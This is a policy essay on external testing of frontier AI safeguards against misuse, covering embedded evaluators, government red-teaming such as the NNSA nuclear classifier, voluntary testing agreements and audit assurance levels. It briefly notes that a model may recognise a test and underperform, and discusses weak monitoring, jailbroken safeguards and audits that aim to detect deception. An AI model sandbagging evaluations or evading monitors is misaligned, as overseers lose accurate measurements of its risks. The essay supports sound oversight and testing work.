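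The risk to employees is real. Sinkewicz's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (1 October 2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety team for allegedly giving confidential information to an outside AI safety organisation. OpenAI said the three had violated its protocols for sensitive information (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026). This is the company's accusation, and a breach of protocol does not by itself show that a rival or a criminal learned anything.

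No company can let each employee decide which secrets to share. But after three dismissals, other employees may hesitate to speak even through an approved channel, since they could misjudge what it covers. An agreement could reduce this hesitation by naming the subjects employees may discuss freely, such as known weaknesses in a filter, and by letting them contact the board's committee without going through a manager. Transluce can already raise concerns with that committee directly.

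### When unpublished evidence changes a judgement

On 20 October 2026, METR published its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July. METR's best guess was that this was correct, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of safeguards and alignment training. Based on examples that were missing from the public version of Anthropic's report, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

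How long a finding of low risk holds depends on why the risk is low. A good filter may keep it low when a stronger model arrives, but if the current model just isn't capable enough to do much harm, the risk could rise with the next one. Someone who had read only the public report might wrongly attribute the low risk to the filter.

METR could also report which way the hidden evidence pointed without publishing the examples. A misuse tester could likewise say, for example, that confidential transcripts made a filter look worse than the published error rate did. Readers would have to trust the tester's judgement, so the statement is more credible from a group whose income doesn't depend on the developer.

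### Whether misuse tests need embedded evaluators

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only a finished model shortly before release misses too much. Some of the worst loss-of-control risks may arise while a company is using a model internally. Many risks depend on a company's procedures and controls as much as on the model. A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Apollo says testing final checkpoints could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development.

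These arguments apply unevenly to misuse. Most customers can't misuse a model until it is released, so a test just before release, under conditions close to those customers will have, can be useful if there is time to act on the result. Internal use is a smaller part of the misuse problem, though a dishonest employee could exploit an unreleased model with weak safeguards. A model that recognises a test could underperform and distort a measurement of its dangerous abilities, but this matters less when testing a separate filter, which only scores the text it receives.

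In misuse testing, the strongest argument for embedding evaluators is that they could examine the developer's procedures. Testers with a good interface can look for jailbreaks from anywhere, but they can't tell from outside whether anyone reads the monitoring alerts at weekends, how long a suspicious account stays open, or whether a banned user can return with a new email address. A developer might therefore give most of its misuse testers structured access and embed only a few people to study monitoring and enforcement.

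Even with access, an evaluator could spend six weeks in an office, read hundreds of documents and learn nothing about how often a safeguard fails. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes building the work around specific safety claims that evaluators try to verify or refute. It also warns that such evaluations may have limited value if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on the company's decisions. OpenAI's September document similarly defines a safety claim as a specific assertion that evidence can test, with its conditions and limits stated.

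Here is how that could work for misuse, with invented numbers. Suppose a developer claims that it suspends more than 95% of accounts that repeatedly seek help with dangerous pathogens, and does so within a day. An embedded evaluator opens 60 test accounts without telling the monitoring staff, and behaves on each as a real attacker might. If the true rate were only 95%, the chance that the staff would catch all 60 in time is:

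0.95^60 ≈ 0.046

Suspension of all 60 accounts would therefore be good evidence for the claim, at least for attackers who behave as the evaluator did. A single missed account would leave the claim in doubt. If the evaluator instead reviewed 60 past suspensions with the monitoring team, they would need more access to confidential records but get much weaker evidence, because the records would leave out every account the team had missed.

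## Governments as testers and as rule-makers

Some of the information a red team needs is a state secret, so a developer can't supply it under any contract. Intelligence and police agencies know which groups have tried to make weapons and where they got stuck. Developers know what their models can do and how their safeguards work. Each side has good reasons to keep its knowledge from the other, so there are some misuse risks that neither can judge alone.

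### What each side knows

The U.S. AI Safety Institute added an appendix on chemical and biological misuse to its January 2025 draft. In it, the institute leaves developers to measure a model's abilities and expects government agencies to share what they know about threat actors, past incidents and emerging scenarios.

The institute sorts the barriers to an attack into technical (such as failed experiments), operational (such as difficulty getting equipment) and motivational (such as fear of being identified). A developer can measure how much its model helps with an experiment, but whether that help is dangerous depends on which barrier is holding real attackers back. A government is more likely than a developer to know this.

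The baking contest shows why this matters. To copy the secret cake, a rival team has to work out the ingredients and then bake well. Suppose the organisers know, from a confidential complaint, that one team has an 80% chance of baking the cake well but only a 10% chance of working out the ingredients:

0.1 × 0.8 = 8%

The developer knows that its model would raise anyone's chance of working out the ingredients to 50%:

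0.5 × 0.8 = 40%

The model makes the team five times as likely to succeed. But if the team already had a 50% chance of working out the ingredients, the model would add nothing. Neither the developer nor the organisers can tell these cases apart without the other's information.

The institute's remedy is a partial exchange of information, in which agencies can give developers threat profiles to test against and developers can consult agencies about sensitive findings. The institute suggests publishing the general method, the broad categories of attacker and how the developer chose its experts. Detailed scenarios, risk estimates for particular scenarios and facts about specific pathogens may be better shared with a limited group. Readers of the public version would learn how the developer assessed the risk, but not how large it was. The institute says only that the agencies' additional context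 "may be available", so developers can't count on getting it.

### A filter for nuclear questions

The best-documented exchange of this kind is between Anthropic and the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency responsible for US nuclear weapons. NNSA experts began red-teaming Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024 to see whether it could help people develop such weapons, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). They worked in a top secret environment, which Anthropic believed was a first for a frontier model. Experts in such a setting can ask questions that would reveal secrets if asked elsewhere.

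Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* describes how Anthropic and the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) built a classifier to detect dangerous nuclear conversations after a year of red teaming. NNSA wrote a list of signs that separate talk about building weapons from talk about energy, medicine or policy, and kept the list's security classification low enough for Anthropic's staff to read it. Anthropic then turned the list into the classifier.

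Anthropic and NNSA tested the classifier on artificial prompts instead of having weapons experts check its decisions on real conversations, because NNSA had to keep some of its knowledge classified and Anthropic had to protect its users' data. Anthropic generated the prompts from examples NNSA provided. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that there were more than 300. NNSA then checked whether the classifier had labelled them correctly.

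The classifier caught 94.8% of the dangerous prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones, so 96.2% of its labels were right overall. Those figures imply that about 73% of the test prompts were dangerous, because every error was a missed dangerous prompt:

(100 − 96.2) / (100 − 94.8) = 3.8 / 5.2 ≈ 0.73

If there were 300 prompts, only about 80 were harmless. A classifier that raises no false alarms on those 80 could still have a false-alarm rate of up to about 3.7%, at the 95% confidence level. In a hypothetical week when 10,000 people discuss nuclear subjects and five of them want a weapon, a classifier with that rate would flag about 370 innocent people along with the five.

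Anthropic took the test as a sign that the classifier would not flag legitimate educational, medical or research discussions. Only after deployment did Anthropic discover that withholding the users' conversations had made the false-alarm rate look better than it was. The classifier flagged some harmless conversations after events in the Middle East had put nuclear weapons in the news. Anthropic's staff found that a further step, which summarises several flagged conversations together, gave enough context to identify these as harmless. The company says the classifier still worked well on real traffic and caught test prompts from employees who didn't know it was running.

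Some routes to a weapon may be too sensitive for NNSA to include in a list it shares with a private company. The test prompts came from NNSA's examples, so anything missing from the list was probably missing from the test too, and a detection rate of 94.8% would not reveal the gap. NNSA could check for such gaps by running secret prompts through the classifier in its own secure environment and telling Anthropic only the score.

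Anthropic withheld information in this case to protect its users' privacy, and it had already let NNSA's experts test its models directly. The government would have had an even harder time assessing a filter if the developer had also kept its design secret.

### What the institutes can compel

Neither CAISI nor UK AISI can force a developer to hand over a model, explain a safeguard or delay a launch. CAISI works through agreements with companies. In May 2026 it signed new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026) reports that these built on earlier voluntary agreements.

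Voluntary access can still be extensive. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of still unreleased models. Developers often gave it versions with safeguards reduced or removed. The agreements support testing in classified environments, and experts from other agencies can take part. However, CAISI can only recommend fixes for the flaws it finds. NIST says the agreements are meant to encourage "voluntary product improvements".

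President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 kept testing voluntary. Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), developers can give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The government must protect the developers' confidential information and intellectual property. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* notes that the order also rules out reading this part as authority for mandatory licensing or preclearance.

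The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* says that whether a model is "covered" depends on its cyber capabilities, which agencies measure with a secret benchmark. A model that was unusually helpful to a poisoner but mediocre at hacking might therefore fall outside the framework, although CAISI could still test it under a separate agreement.

According to a legal analysis in Lawfare, Title VII of the Defense Production Act, an older statute, lets officials take testimony and inspect a firm's books, records and property. The analysis argues that using these provisions to govern frontier models would go well beyond their marginal role in the act. Even a generous reading of them would mainly help officials learn what a company already knows, while finding an unknown jailbreak requires attacking the model.

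UK AISI has no statutory powers over developers either, and almost all the leading developers are foreign. It relies on its reputation for finding flaws that companies want to fix, which gives developers a reason to cooperate but doesn't oblige them to. Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos 5.1 from the institute before the model's launch.

The US government has far more influence than its formal powers give it. Constantin reported in July 2026 that the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI (*The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*). The government is also a large customer and has shown it will punish a supplier. In February, it told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology (O'Brien and Toropin, *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*).

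That quarrel was about military uses of Claude, not testing, but *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (Salem, 2026) noted that it could affect the joint nuclear work. Government testing of Anthropic's models evidently continued, since by September the White House wanted US agencies to see them before British agencies did. A company that has watched this happen may hesitate to refuse a nominally voluntary request.

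### The dispute over British access

On 22 September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with UK AISI until US authorities had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026). A senior official justified the request by saying "they're American companies", and said the policy applied to every new frontier model.

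Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), a Reuters story, also reports that the White House wanted to make sure US systems were secure before partners received the models. This is a reasonable argument for a short delay, because if a model can find flaws in government software, the people who defend that software should have time to fix them first. The delay should end when they have finished, whereas a claim based on the companies' nationality could be used to withhold models indefinitely.

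UK AISI could still test the public versions of the three models, as any customer could. It would have lacked what made its earlier work so productive, such as model versions without safeguards and the filters' scores for each attack.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed the request, so developers could again give UK AISI early access to new models without defying the White House, though they had no duty to. The companies and Trump's representatives did not immediately comment, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

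Even a temporary rule that US agencies test first can leave other testers less time. Suppose a developer finishes a model six weeks (30 working days) before launch. If a US review took the full 30 calendar days allowed by the June order, or about 21 working days, British testers would have about nine working days left. The developer could postpone the launch, but it would need the US government's permission to let both institutes test at once.

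### Independent of the company, but not of the state

Government testers don't depend on developers for fees, and a government has more reason than any company to care about harm to its citizens. A government that took all of that harm into account would search harder for misuse risks than a developer would, and would accept more disclosure of commercial secrets. It might still give little weight to victims abroad.

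A government that tests models may also have a use for a dangerous one, so it may not be neutral about what to report. The Congressional Research Service says the June order directs agencies to assess how advanced models might serve both defensive and offensive cyber operations. NIST says CAISI's agreements should help the government understand the state of international AI competition. An agency that finds a reliable way to make a model attack foreign networks could prefer to keep it secret, though there is no public evidence that any agency has done so.

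The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the order on related grounds. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign intelligence, both sets the secret threshold and decides which models cross it, and no outsider has the standing to catch a mistake. The article proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, check the assessments. These centres are not paid by developers and already have secure buildings and trained staff, so they could probably find technical errors. But because the government sponsors them, they would do less to address a conflict between national interests and public safety.

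The testing rules were also secret. The White House finalised its voluntary framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Without the framework, an outsider can't judge what a federal review of a model means.

The British government, which runs UK AISI, also has national interests, since it has intelligence agencies and wants AI companies to invest in the country. Using testers from two countries reduces the problem, because one government may want a flaw fixed that the other would rather keep secret. It also gives developers two lists of flaws to compare, which helps them estimate how many both teams missed. The September request would have let one government decide whether developers got either benefit.

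The administration has since moved towards private testers as well. Its AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, began work in October by telling developers to report incidents, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (Political Wire, 2026), quoting Semafor, reports that on 3 December the task force's chairs and company leaders set deadlines for four goals of a nonbinding accord, including hiring external safety auditors by the end of the month. How much these auditors add will depend on who counts as external and what the companies must show them.

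### What the rules require

Most existing rules encourage outside testing without requiring it. The table compares eight sets of rules, including voluntary standards and one proposal, as they stood in early December 2026.

| Rule | Status | Must outsiders test? | Who qualifies? | What must they see? | Who sees the results? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice | In force for companies that signed | Yes, with exemptions | Independent specialists with sound security | Access and information suited to the risk | EU AI Office; the public gets a summary where needed |
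| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | No | Not specified | Not specified | The public, with redactions |
| New York's RAISE Act | Starts on 1 January 2027 | No | Not specified | Not specified | The public, with redactions |
| US Executive Order 14409 | In force, voluntary for developers | No | Federal agencies | The model, for up to 30 days | The agencies, under confidentiality rules |
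| Seoul commitments | Voluntary pledge from 2024 | Only "as appropriate" | Outside evaluators, home governments and others | Not specified | The public; trusted bodies get more |
| Japan's red-teaming guide | Voluntary guidance | No | People skilled in attacks, the system and its field | Depends on the type of test | Mainly the organisation itself |
| AEF-1 | Voluntary standard | No; it applies when they do | Evaluators who meet conditions on independence | A minimum level of access | Set by conditions on transparency |
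| Assurance levels in *Frontier AI Auditing* | Proposal | Yes, for frontier developers | Stricter at each level | More at each level | Boards and executives, sometimes regulators; the public gets a summary |

The EU Code comes closest to a general duty to use outside testers. It covers models that may pose a "systemic risk", a category in the EU's AI Act for the most capable general-purpose models. Signing the Code is voluntary, but the Act's duties are binding, so a company that refuses to sign, as Meta did, must show in another way that it meets them. Unlike CAISI and UK AISI, the European Commission can demand access to a model and appoint independent experts to evaluate it, and since August 2026 it has been able to enforce the Act's duties with fines.

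A company that signed the Code can skip external evaluation in two situations. One is when the new model is at least as safe, for the risk in question, as a model that has already gone through the process. This is sensible for a minor update but riskier for safeguards, because models with similar abilities can differ greatly in how easily people jailbreak them, and the developer is the first to judge whether its new model is similar enough.

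The other exemption applies when the company looks for qualified evaluators early and can't find any. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. This could happen often in biology and nuclear physics, where few people have the expertise and some of them work for governments that won't make them available. The exemption keeps a shortage of experts from blocking every launch, but it excuses companies from outside testing in the fields where a mistake could do the most harm.

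When outsiders do test, the Code requires the company to give them suitable access, information and time. The information can include the system prompt, relevant training data and earlier test results. "Suitable" leaves much open to dispute, but a tester given only a chat window can at least cite a written standard. California and New York give outside testers nothing similar.

### Twenty business days

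The Code treats at least 20 business days as adequate for most evaluations. That period has to cover designing the tests, fixing problems with them, running them and analysing the results.

Actual testing periods have often been shorter. METR got access to OpenAI's o3 about three weeks (15 working days) before its release in April 2025. Some of OpenAI's other tests that spring reportedly lasted only days. The US order allows at most about 21 working days, roughly the Code's minimum.

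The length of access also doesn't determine how much testing gets done. In 20 days, two people can do 40 person-days of testing, while one person who spends half of each day waiting for a working account does ten. UK AISI broke GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards with six hours of work, so a short test can be enough to prove that a safeguard is weak. The 20-day figure matters more when testers find nothing, because a longer search might still succeed, as it did in Anthropic's public challenge.

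### Disclosure laws and voluntary promises

California's SB 53 relies on public disclosure. Large developers must publish a framework describing how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and safeguards. When they release a new frontier model, they must also report how far outside evaluators were involved. A company can comply by reporting that it used none. It may redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but it must explain the nature of the redactions and keep the full version for five years. Customers and journalists can see which developers avoid outside testing, and investigators might later learn what a company redacted.

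In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, which would have required yearly audits by independent third parties. New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, follows SB 53 closely and adds an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act specifies what a developer must disclose to a red team.

Sixteen companies made the Seoul commitments at an international summit in May 2024, and others joined later. They promised to consider the results of outside evaluations as appropriate, and to explain how, if at all, outsiders take part in assessing risks. The possible evaluators they named include their home governments and other bodies those governments consider suitable. Although Britain co-hosted the summit, under that wording an American company could plausibly withhold a model from UK AISI at the US government's request without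 breaking its promise.

The Japan AI Safety Institute's guide to running red-team exercises advises organisations to combine people who know how to attack AI systems with people who know the system and the field in which customers will use it. It classes tests as black-box, grey-box or white-box by how much the attackers know beforehand, and lets the organisation choose which to use. A developer could follow the guide with its own staff.

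AEF-1, a standard from a group of evaluation organisations called the AI Evaluator Forum, sets minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency in third-party evaluations. A common minimum could strengthen evaluators' position in negotiations with developers, since a developer that rejects one evaluator's terms would get much the same terms from the next. But an evaluator that needs the work can ignore the standard, and developers can choose to hire an evaluator that ignores it.

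### How much assurance an audit gives

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels, each of which indicates how confident readers can be in an audit's conclusions. They differ from the access levels proposed by Charnock and colleagues, which describe what testers get.

| Level | Time | Main access | What it could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, filter switches and some internal documents | Abilities that are hard to draw out; gaps between documents and practice |
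| 2, moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access, safety documents, incident records and staff interviews | Problems in areas the auditors didn't sample; determined concealment |
| 3, high | Several years | White-box access and authority to examine anything | Sophisticated deception; weaknesses the whole industry shares |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Full access, tamper-evident records and surprise inspections | Designed to detect active deception |

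The paper recommends level 1 as a baseline for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. It describes level 1 as the highest level in practice in January 2026 and predicts that level 2 will become feasible by mid-2026 if companies and auditors invest enough. Levels 3 and 4 still need technical research.

For misuse, the step from level 1 to level 2 matters most. A level 1 auditor might report finding no evidence, after three weeks of tests, that a model can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. The auditor would largely rely on the company's account of how it runs its safeguards. At level 2, auditors would reproduce some of the company's own tests, interview staff, and check that the model they tested is the one customers use.

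Higher audit levels also require more independence. A single organisation with ordinary conflict-of-interest disclosures can do a level 1 audit. A level 2 auditor would need accreditation, income from several sources, published terms of engagement and a waiting period for staff who move between auditing and industry. The paper also proposes a non-profit body to inspect the auditors, similar to the one that oversees financial auditors in the United States. No such body exists for AI yet, so distinguishing good auditors from lenient ones is left to the market for now.

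By this measure, OpenAI's embedded assessments fall between the two levels. Apollo's four months on site are long enough for level 2, but OpenAI approves the list of employees who may speak to Apollo's staff, and level 2 calls for interviews across safety, security, policy and product teams. Transluce's six weeks fit level 1 better, even though its people work inside the company.

The December accord could lead to audits at either level. An auditor hired by the end of the month could finish a level 1 review of one system early in 2027. A level 2 audit would take until at least the spring, and several new models may come out before then. The paper therefore recommends that auditors state the conditions under which their findings hold, and that a finding lapse automatically when the company changes the system enough that those conditions no longer hold.
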